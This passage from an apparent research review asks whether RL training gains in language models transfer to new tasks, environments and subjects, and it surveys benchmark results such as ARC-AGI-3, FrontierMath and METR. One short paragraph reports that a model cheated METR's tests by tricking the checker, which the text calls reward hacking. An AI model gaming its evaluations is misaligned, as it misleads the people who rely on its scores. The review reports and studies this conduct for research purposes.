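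They also need a baseline that already answers in the right format, through either training with a format-only reward or worked examples in the prompt. In Du and colleagues' tests, worked examples raised GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% after RL. On MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Format could therefore explain nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K, but perhaps not its gain on MATH-500. However, the same examples lowered the RL-trained model's MATH-500 score to 45.0%, so they may have been a poor prompt for that benchmark. A fair comparison would use the best prompt for each model.

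Testing on problems written after the model's training data was collected guards against memorised answers. Testing several model families shows whether a result is specific to one. Each model still needs its own random-reward run, even outside the Qwen family, because the OLMo 2 checkpoint gained up to 48 points when rewards were assigned by coin toss.

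## How well do gains transfer to different tasks?

If a training run passes all these controls, the model has really improved at its training tasks, but it may not have improved at others. Gains usually transfer well to harder tasks of the same kind and poorly to new environments. For new subjects and work that no program can grade, transfer depends heavily on the starting model and the reward.

### Harder tasks of the same kind

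Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each of their five environments into easy and hard, according to how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on them before RL. They then trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. These are the scores on hard test tasks:

| Environment | Before RL | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping website (WebShop) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
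| Questions with a search tool (SearchQA) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points, which is 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. In the search environment, the share was only 64%. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how an environment works, such as which commands it accepts. Not knowing the commands causes failures on both easy and hard tasks, so learning them from easy tasks helps with both.

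Training on easy tasks first and then hard ones often worked best. In the crafting game, this raised the hard-task score to 64.0, compared with 52.3 for training on both together.

Results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA*, models trained on the two lowest difficulty levels also improved on the third, though by amounts that varied between topics. Training on levels one to four produced little improvement on level five, where the base model solved only 3% of problems.

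A model may also learn a shortcut that stops working on harder problems. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. Scores rose, but often because RL had reinforced superficial rules of thumb rather than teaching a new way of reasoning.

### New environments

In a new environment the commands, the feedback and the necessary background knowledge can all change. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in the other four. The table gives changes in points:

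| Trained in | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 | +12.2 (grid world) | −2.4 (household) |
| Search | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 (shopping) | −9.8 (household) |
| Crafting | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 (grid world) | +1.0 (search) |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 (grid world) | −1.6 (search) |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 (crafting) | −18.3 (shopping) |

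The averages combine large gains and large losses. Before RL, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the shopping website's search box. Training with the search tool taught it to search for the key details instead, which also helped on the shopping website. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model trained there came to depend on that list. Its score on the shopping website fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

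Training in a second environment after the first usually added a skill without removing the old one. Over all 20 ordered pairs of environments, the score in the first environment fell by about 2 points on average. The largest drop was in the crafting game, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after search training. Sometimes the model instead scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there. A model trained in the household and then in the grid world scored 75.6 in the grid world, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in the grid world.

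Training in a second environment added very little to performance in environments the model had not trained in. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the gain in the three remaining environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. The order sometimes mattered. Training in grid world and then search gave a household score 10 points higher than the reverse order, but that score, 24.1, was still below the untrained model's 26.6.

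Xi and colleagues also trained a model on a random mixture of all five environments, and it did about as well as models trained in them one after another. Mixing therefore produces a single model that is good in every environment it was trained in. There was no sixth environment to test the model in, so this result isn't evidence of transfer.

### What predicts the damage

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) mostly found losses where Xi and colleagues had found small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the shopping website, in the household, on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid) and in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model could do almost nothing in two of these environments, so they prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of RL on shopping, and the other also had SFT on example rollouts from shopping, the household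 and the laboratory.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models scored lower after training than before it in 16 of 18 tests outside the training environment. For instance, training on household tasks lowered the shopping score by 8 or 19 points, depending on which version of the model they started from. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of training raised the shopping score by 6 points. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' models had already learned the basics of the test environments, so they had more skill to lose.

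The useful comparison is therefore how much each environment damaged the others. For the version with SFT, the results were:

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per rollout | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| Shopping | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

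The first measure is how much text the agent must read at each step. The second is a rough measure of planning that counts every failed rollout as 50 steps. Training in the two environments that required a lot of both reading and planning harmed performance on other tasks the least.

Household training cut the laboratory score from 18.0 to 10.0, while Sokoban training cut it only to 13.0, even though the household resembles the laboratory much more than Sokoban does. Liu and colleagues infer that the demands on the agent matter more than the setting. A model may need to plan several moves ahead to solve an abstract puzzle, but may succeed in a realistic household by following a fixed routine.

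Four environments are too few to establish this, and three of them hardly differ in steps per rollout. Household training also produced the largest gain on its own task, so the model may have changed more. As a check, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the Sokoban score had risen by 68 points. The model then lost an average of 4.7 points on the other tasks, still less than the 6.7 lost after household training. But its laboratory score had fallen to 9.7, which was no longer higher than after household training.

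An experiment by Liu and colleagues better supports the idea that the amount an agent reads during training affects transfer. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in half of the rollouts. Compared with training without these details, scores outside the training environment were higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its value before training, so the extra text mostly reduced the losses that training caused in other environments.

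Explicit reasoning had a larger effect. When the model trained on household tasks without writing out its reasoning, its shopping score ended at 1.0 instead of 30.5. One version of the model did slightly better on the household tasks without reasoning, which suggests that it had found patterns that worked only there. But after training on shopping, Sokoban scores were higher without reasoning. Liu and colleagues also switched reasoning off during the tests, so the low shopping score may be partly due to the test conditions rather than what the model learned.

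The paper treats SFT on example rollouts as a form of mid-training. The examples included shopping, and the SFT helped preserve that skill. Training on Sokoban cut the shopping score by 19 points without the SFT and by 4 points with it. The examples did not include Sokoban, and after training on shopping, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with the SFT but stayed at about 12.5 without it. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use a model therefore has a reason to make mid-training broad.

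### New rules and new subjects

Most of the evidence that RL generalises comes from comparisons with SFT. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks, then changed one feature of each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

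| What changed | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Direction words, in text (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card colour, in images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City, in images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL and SFT differed sharply, but the tests were variants of the same two tasks, and RL gained only 3.5 points on new card values. The SFT model's drop to 1.3% probably means that it kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Without some SFT first, every RL run failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to mark. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

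Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, by GRPO or by SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model:

| Average of four benchmarks | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medical questions | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
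| Conversation, common sense, instructions and factual errors | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Most of the apparent transfer in the second row comes from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with RL and to 68.6 with SFT. Both methods produced this jump from training on mathematics alone, so the base model was probably failing to answer properly, as in many of the experiments with random rewards. On the other three benchmarks in that row, RL added about 10 points on average and SFT about 1. RL raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, while SFT lowered it to 21.9.

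SFT's losses in the last row may also be partly due to the form of its answers. Its score on questions about a passage of text fell to 1.7%, which is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone. RL's gains in that row were uneven, with instruction-following rising only from 69.2 to 70.0.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained by RL consistently transferred better. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence. But it used only one model family, and Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training had opposite effects on planning and tool use in Qwen and Gemma.

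SFT can sometimes transfer well. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that SFT on long chains of thought consistently improves other kinds of reasoning, while SFT on short ones helps little or not at all. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's advantage in models that read images largely to training data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

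### Why RL forgets less

A model can keep its other skills without improving them, so forgetting and transfer need separate explanations. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. At equal scores on the new task, the RL copies had kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks than the SFT copies. The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones on the new task:

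KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. Before training, the model gives the first 70% of the time, the second 10%, and a wrong answer 20%. RL rewards both acceptable answers equally, so it might change these rates to 87%, 12% and 1%, a divergence of about 0.43. If the SFT examples all happen to use the second answer, the model might end at 1%, 98% and 1%, which is just as accurate but has a divergence of about 3.3. RL tends to find the nearby solution because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

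In a small image classifier, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%, so other factors also affect forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small classifier on SFT examples chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from ending with a low divergence, which doesn't require a reward.

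*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. RL caused less forgetting than SFT mainly because it trained the model on its own current answers. Removing the explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused forgetting, but there was much less when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data.

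RL causes less forgetting than SFT on the same task, but Liu and colleagues' agents still lost up to 19 points in environments they were no longer trained in.

### Knowledge and habits

In training, a model learns both knowledge, such as the commands a website accepts or the method for one type of equation, and habits, such as checking an answer or abandoning a failed approach. Habits can transfer more widely because they can apply to tasks with no facts in common.

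*REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced the puzzle collection of that name, reports that a model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved by 29.1% on algebra and 22.3% on geometry without practising either. The paper interprets this as a sign of general procedural skill, but all the puzzles come from the same collection, so the model may also have learned something about their common form.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tries to separate strategy from execution by comparing a model trained on a mixture of synthetic tasks with one trained more narrowly, testing both on mathematics that neither had practised. The mixed model was better at recognising the structure of a problem and scored higher on five harder benchmarks, while the narrow model was better at long mechanical calculation and scored higher on MATH500. The proposed explanation is that a preference for looking at structure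 carries over to a new subject, but executing the steps still takes practice in that subject.

Huan and colleagues' comparison of wording fits this account. On mathematics problems, RL mainly changed how likely the model was to use words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while SFT also affected many words unrelated to the task. This is only indirect evidence, since a model can write "but" without reconsidering anything.

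RL does not always teach models to check their work. Xi and colleagues had another model classify their agents' failures, and in every environment more than 10% of the failures involved an agent that was confident it had finished and did not verify the result. Models trained in the household environment also did not learn to refine a search. One of them repeated nearly the same query and answer until it ran out of turns. A habit probably has to be rewarded during training before it can transfer, and checking adds little reward in an environment where the first answer is usually right. Harmful habits can also transfer, as the grid-world model's reliance on a list of actions showed.

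### Work without a checkable answer

Even the conversation and common-sense benchmarks that Huan and colleagues used have correct answers, so they say little about writing or judgement.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests transfer more directly by separately varying the prompts a model trains on and the source of its reward. The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training with a verifier led to only limited improvement in open-ended answers, regardless of the prompts used. Larger gains required a reward model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

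RL on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code surprisingly well, nearly as much as RL on mathematics with a verifier. As with random rewards, the training probably drew out ability the models already had, so chat training may not replace mathematics training once these easy gains run out.

The open-ended results are limited because other models judged the answers, and those judges may favour the same style as the reward model. The pattern held with several reward models and several judges, which makes this less likely, but they could all favour the same style. The experiments also covered only single answers without extended reasoning, so they don't test long projects.

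Developers can score open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model applies to each answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, describes work in which training on a mix of verifiable problems and rubric-graded questions gave better results than training on either alone. It also covers systems for creative writing that compare two drafts using written principles, and others that generate new criteria for each request. These methods apply RL to writing directly, rather than relying on training in mathematics to improve writing as well.

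At least one large model was built on the same assumption. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that its developers used program checks and model-based verifiers for tasks with definite answers, and a separate reward model for the rest. This reward model compares each response with a fixed reference, and the developers penalised it during its own training when it preferred the right response for a bad reason. Their choice shows that they did not rely on transfer from mathematics to writing, though it doesn't prove that such transfer is weak.

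### From five environments to thousands

Xi et al. and Liu et al. measured transfer in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained in one or two environments. They found that a large gain in one environment can come with no gain, or a loss, in another. These results can't be used to estimate the rate of transfer for a much larger model trained in thousands of environments.

A model is less likely to keep relying on a narrow shortcut when it trains on many kinds of task. For example, relying on a list of permitted actions works if every task supplies one, but fails if half of them do not. Broad training also makes a new task more likely to resemble one the model has practised. That would make the model more useful without improving its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and researchers could not tell from a benchmark score whether that ability had improved unless the developer disclosed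 the training environments. Larger models may also start with better general habits for RL to strengthen.

There are also reasons to doubt that gains will transfer. Thousands of environments may still share the same few tools and types of verifier, so a model could learn shortcuts that work in all of them. Long RL runs can also move a model further from its starting point, and Liu and colleagues' longer runs did more harm to performance on other tasks.

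The small rise from 3.4 to 3.8 points with a second environment can't be reliably extrapolated, because the benefit of variety might appear only with dozens or hundreds of environments. A developer could measure this benefit by keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, spreading them over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, and testing each model on whole families of tasks left out of training. If scores on those families rose steadily with the number of environments, narrow transfer in small experiments would be weak evidence about transfer in the largest models.

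## What do the strongest systems show about new problems?

Outsiders can't run that experiment on the largest models because developers don't publish their training tasks. They can only look at how the strongest systems do on problems that seem new, and a high score there can have several causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, credits years of work on pre-training, RL and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. A model may also score higher because it reasons for longer or runs inside better software.

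A problem can be new because nobody has solved it before, or because it belongs to a kind of task that the model never practised. An open mathematical conjecture is new in the first sense, but not in the second if the model has practised thousands of proofs.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each level compares the model's number of actions with a person's:

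level score = (person's actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, about three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

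Squaring the ratio of a person's actions to the model's makes this progress look more sudden than it was. A model that finished every level with five times as many actions as a person would score 4%, and one that used 1.25 times as many would score 64%. But ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do, so most of the rise probably came from games that earlier models could not work out at all.

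The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, but the format has been public since March. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warns that even a carefully built test can lose its value as training data expands to target it. Opus 5 was the first strong candidate for this problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the unpublished games.

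Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, gives some support to that suspicion. Opus 5 was about ten points ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it scored 43.4, a statistical tie with the earlier Fable 5. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

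### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, not ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

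| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Training can't explain the gap between the two harnesses, because the model is the same in both. The choice of harness also matters more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

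Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The title of OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), implies a starting score near 13%, so OpenAI may have used different games from those behind the official 7.8%.

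The higher score is still a fair measurement of what a customer could get from Astra. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He has good reason to distinguish the two, because Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

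The Standard score also measures more than reasoning. If a model loses its reasoning between moves, its score depends partly on how well it takes notes. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes as precise and dense, and described a shorthand that Astra invented for each game's objects, rules and plans. Some of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% may therefore come from better note-taking.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median covers only players who completed the level, all members of the public with no special experience of puzzles. At launch, The Decoder described a stricter comparison, with the second-best of ten first-time players. By either standard, Astra learned the rules of games it had not seen, which it could not have done by recalling stored solutions. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have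 fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format.

### Hard problems with and without known answers

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the test and know the answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra, or 42 of the 43 problems in the current set. Epoch AI issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for a rise this large.

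Astra did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied hundreds of problems that remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of these conjectures into a benchmark, choosing the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each attempt is limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

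A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The run cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. The result is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10% on problems like these. That rate is low, but each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

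This result has better controls than any other on open problems. The problem statements were fixed before the test. Most were in a public library, and Bloom reviewed the new ones. An independent program compared each proof with the original statement. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended before anyone had published a solution to any of the problems. People chose the problems before seeing which ones the model could solve, so the results include every failure.

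Tier 4 requires only a final answer, while the Erdős set requires a complete formal proof, which may explain part of the gap between 98% and 3%. The rest is probably due to how the problems were chosen, since every Tier 4 problem had already been solved, while the Erdős set contains only problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's model did not follow the benchmark's protocol, so the number it solved can't be compared with Astra's two.

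### How much of OpenAI's mathematics has anyone checked?

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the success rate was about 9%. The real rate may be lower, since some families contain only partial progress.

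When OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems in August, it admitted that its model had failed on others but didn't say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, so the model's success rate is unknown. Older models have since reproduced at least one of the ten. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a long-sought kind of algebraic object, through their ordinary chat interfaces. They did so only after OpenAI had shown that a proof existed, which is a large hint. Still, it suggests that older models could have produced some of these results if someone had asked, without a newly trained ability.

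OpenAI says that a single agent produced most of the October results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work until the model is released. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than a person at OpenAI, came up with some of the more specialised questions. If it did, the 9% would be weak evidence of how well the model does on questions that other people bring.

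About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about the majority without Lean proofs. One of the most prominent, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

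Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI's other announcements this autumn have run into this difficulty. In September it claimed that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution.

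A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is more serious. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, and called this part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description specifically excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If he is right, OpenAI's description could be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

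### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked of the famous results is a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof within a day. They used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

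The problem was clearly unsolved before this proof, and the proof was checked outside Anthropic. But it is hard to use as evidence about RL, because Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude and Anthropic has not said how it trained that version.

Alpöge also steered the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and replaced a step that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude then worked out how long the resulting chain of transformations had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he hasn't yet mastered them. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

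The result rules out the strong claim that models trained this way can only rearrange what people already know how to prove. It doesn't contradict the coverage experiments, which compared the same model before and after RL. Nobody has published such a comparison for a system of this class.

### Research, software and long tasks

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues looked at work that no program can check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

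Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The judges had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Still, the agents did well at the parts of the work that a program can test and badly at those that depend on judgement.

Software benchmarks have a different problem, because the program that checks solutions can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so a change of a few points near the top of the scale doesn't show whether coding ability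 has risen or fallen. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability.

METR tries to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours in METR's January 2026 table, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer ones.

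When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's cheating changed the estimate, and METR did not regard the result as robust. If a model tricks the checker without doing the task, the run is scored as a success, even though anyone who reads the record would see that it failed. Near the upper limit of the task set, a few such runs can change the estimate greatly. This is reward hacking in a test instead of in training, and RL could make it more common.

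Longer time horizons show that models have become much better at sustained work on software, but not whether that ability extends to kinds of work outside METR's task set.

### General skill or wider training?

These results may mean that broad training has produced a general skill at solving problems. Another possible explanation is that developers have trained models on more kinds of task, whatever the cost, so fewer tasks are unfamiliar. Either explanation would lead us to expect success on open mathematical problems, because developers can train models on proofs and check them by computer. The mathematical results are the most impressive evidence of ability, but they do little to show which explanation is right.

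If the strongest systems have a general skill, they should score well on a new kind of test from the first day. If familiarity matters most, scores should start low and climb quickly once developers can build similar tasks. Results on ARC-AGI-3 mostly fit the second pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both of the benchmark's predecessors, which use static puzzles, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. However, it scored much higher when its reasoning was retained, which suggests that the harness caused part of the failure.

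Scores on private tests should rise along with scores on public ones if the skill is general, and lag behind if developers train for the public format. Opus 5's score on Witness fits the second prediction, though this is one model on one person's test. A Witness score for Astra would be more informative, since Astra improved more on ARC-AGI-3.

The third difference concerns work that no program can score, such as research judgement. If the systems have learned a general skill, their research judgement should improve about as fast as their mathematics. Judgement would lag if the gains come from wider training, at least until developers find a way to reward it. Kirgis and colleagues' two cases look like this kind of lag.

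The evidence so far leans towards wider training, but only if "kind of task" is defined broadly. Astra had not practised the games it played, and neither Claude nor OpenAI's models had practised the theorems they proved. What they learned carries over to new tasks within a family, as it did for the small agents that went from easy shopping tasks to hard ones, but it is much less clear that it carries over to a new family. The most direct test would be a new interactive benchmark in an unfamiliar format, with each developer's own memory features switched on and only models whose training ended before anyone had seen the format. A first-day score on that benchmark close to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence for a general skill.

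## How does AI's need for data compare with a person's?

If developers have broadened their models mainly by training on more kinds of task, the effort of adding another kind depends on how much data a model needs to learn it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that models need vastly more data than people and that this has hardly improved in recent years. He attributes most progress to wider and better data, and sees RL mainly as a way to produce it, by using computation to find rollouts that a verifier accepts.

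### Two hundred million words

Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood. Reaching that total would take 100,000 hours, or 15 hours a day for 18 years, so the estimate is high. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million words |
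|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen3) | 180,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is true only at the top of this range. He also counts each word as one token, but English words average about 1.3 tokens, so the ratios should be about a quarter lower. That difference hardly matters for gaps this large.

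His second comparison is more relevant to RL because it concerns what happens after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but Patel says a model needs at least hundreds of experts for each skill. These experts write example answers and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

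The number of attempts is plausible. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 rollouts per task in each run and five runs over the task's life, or 320 in total. The number of experts is less certain, because Patel infers it from job advertisements. A company may also hire hundreds of people to finish sooner or to get more varied examples, so the headcount doesn't show how few experts a model needs.

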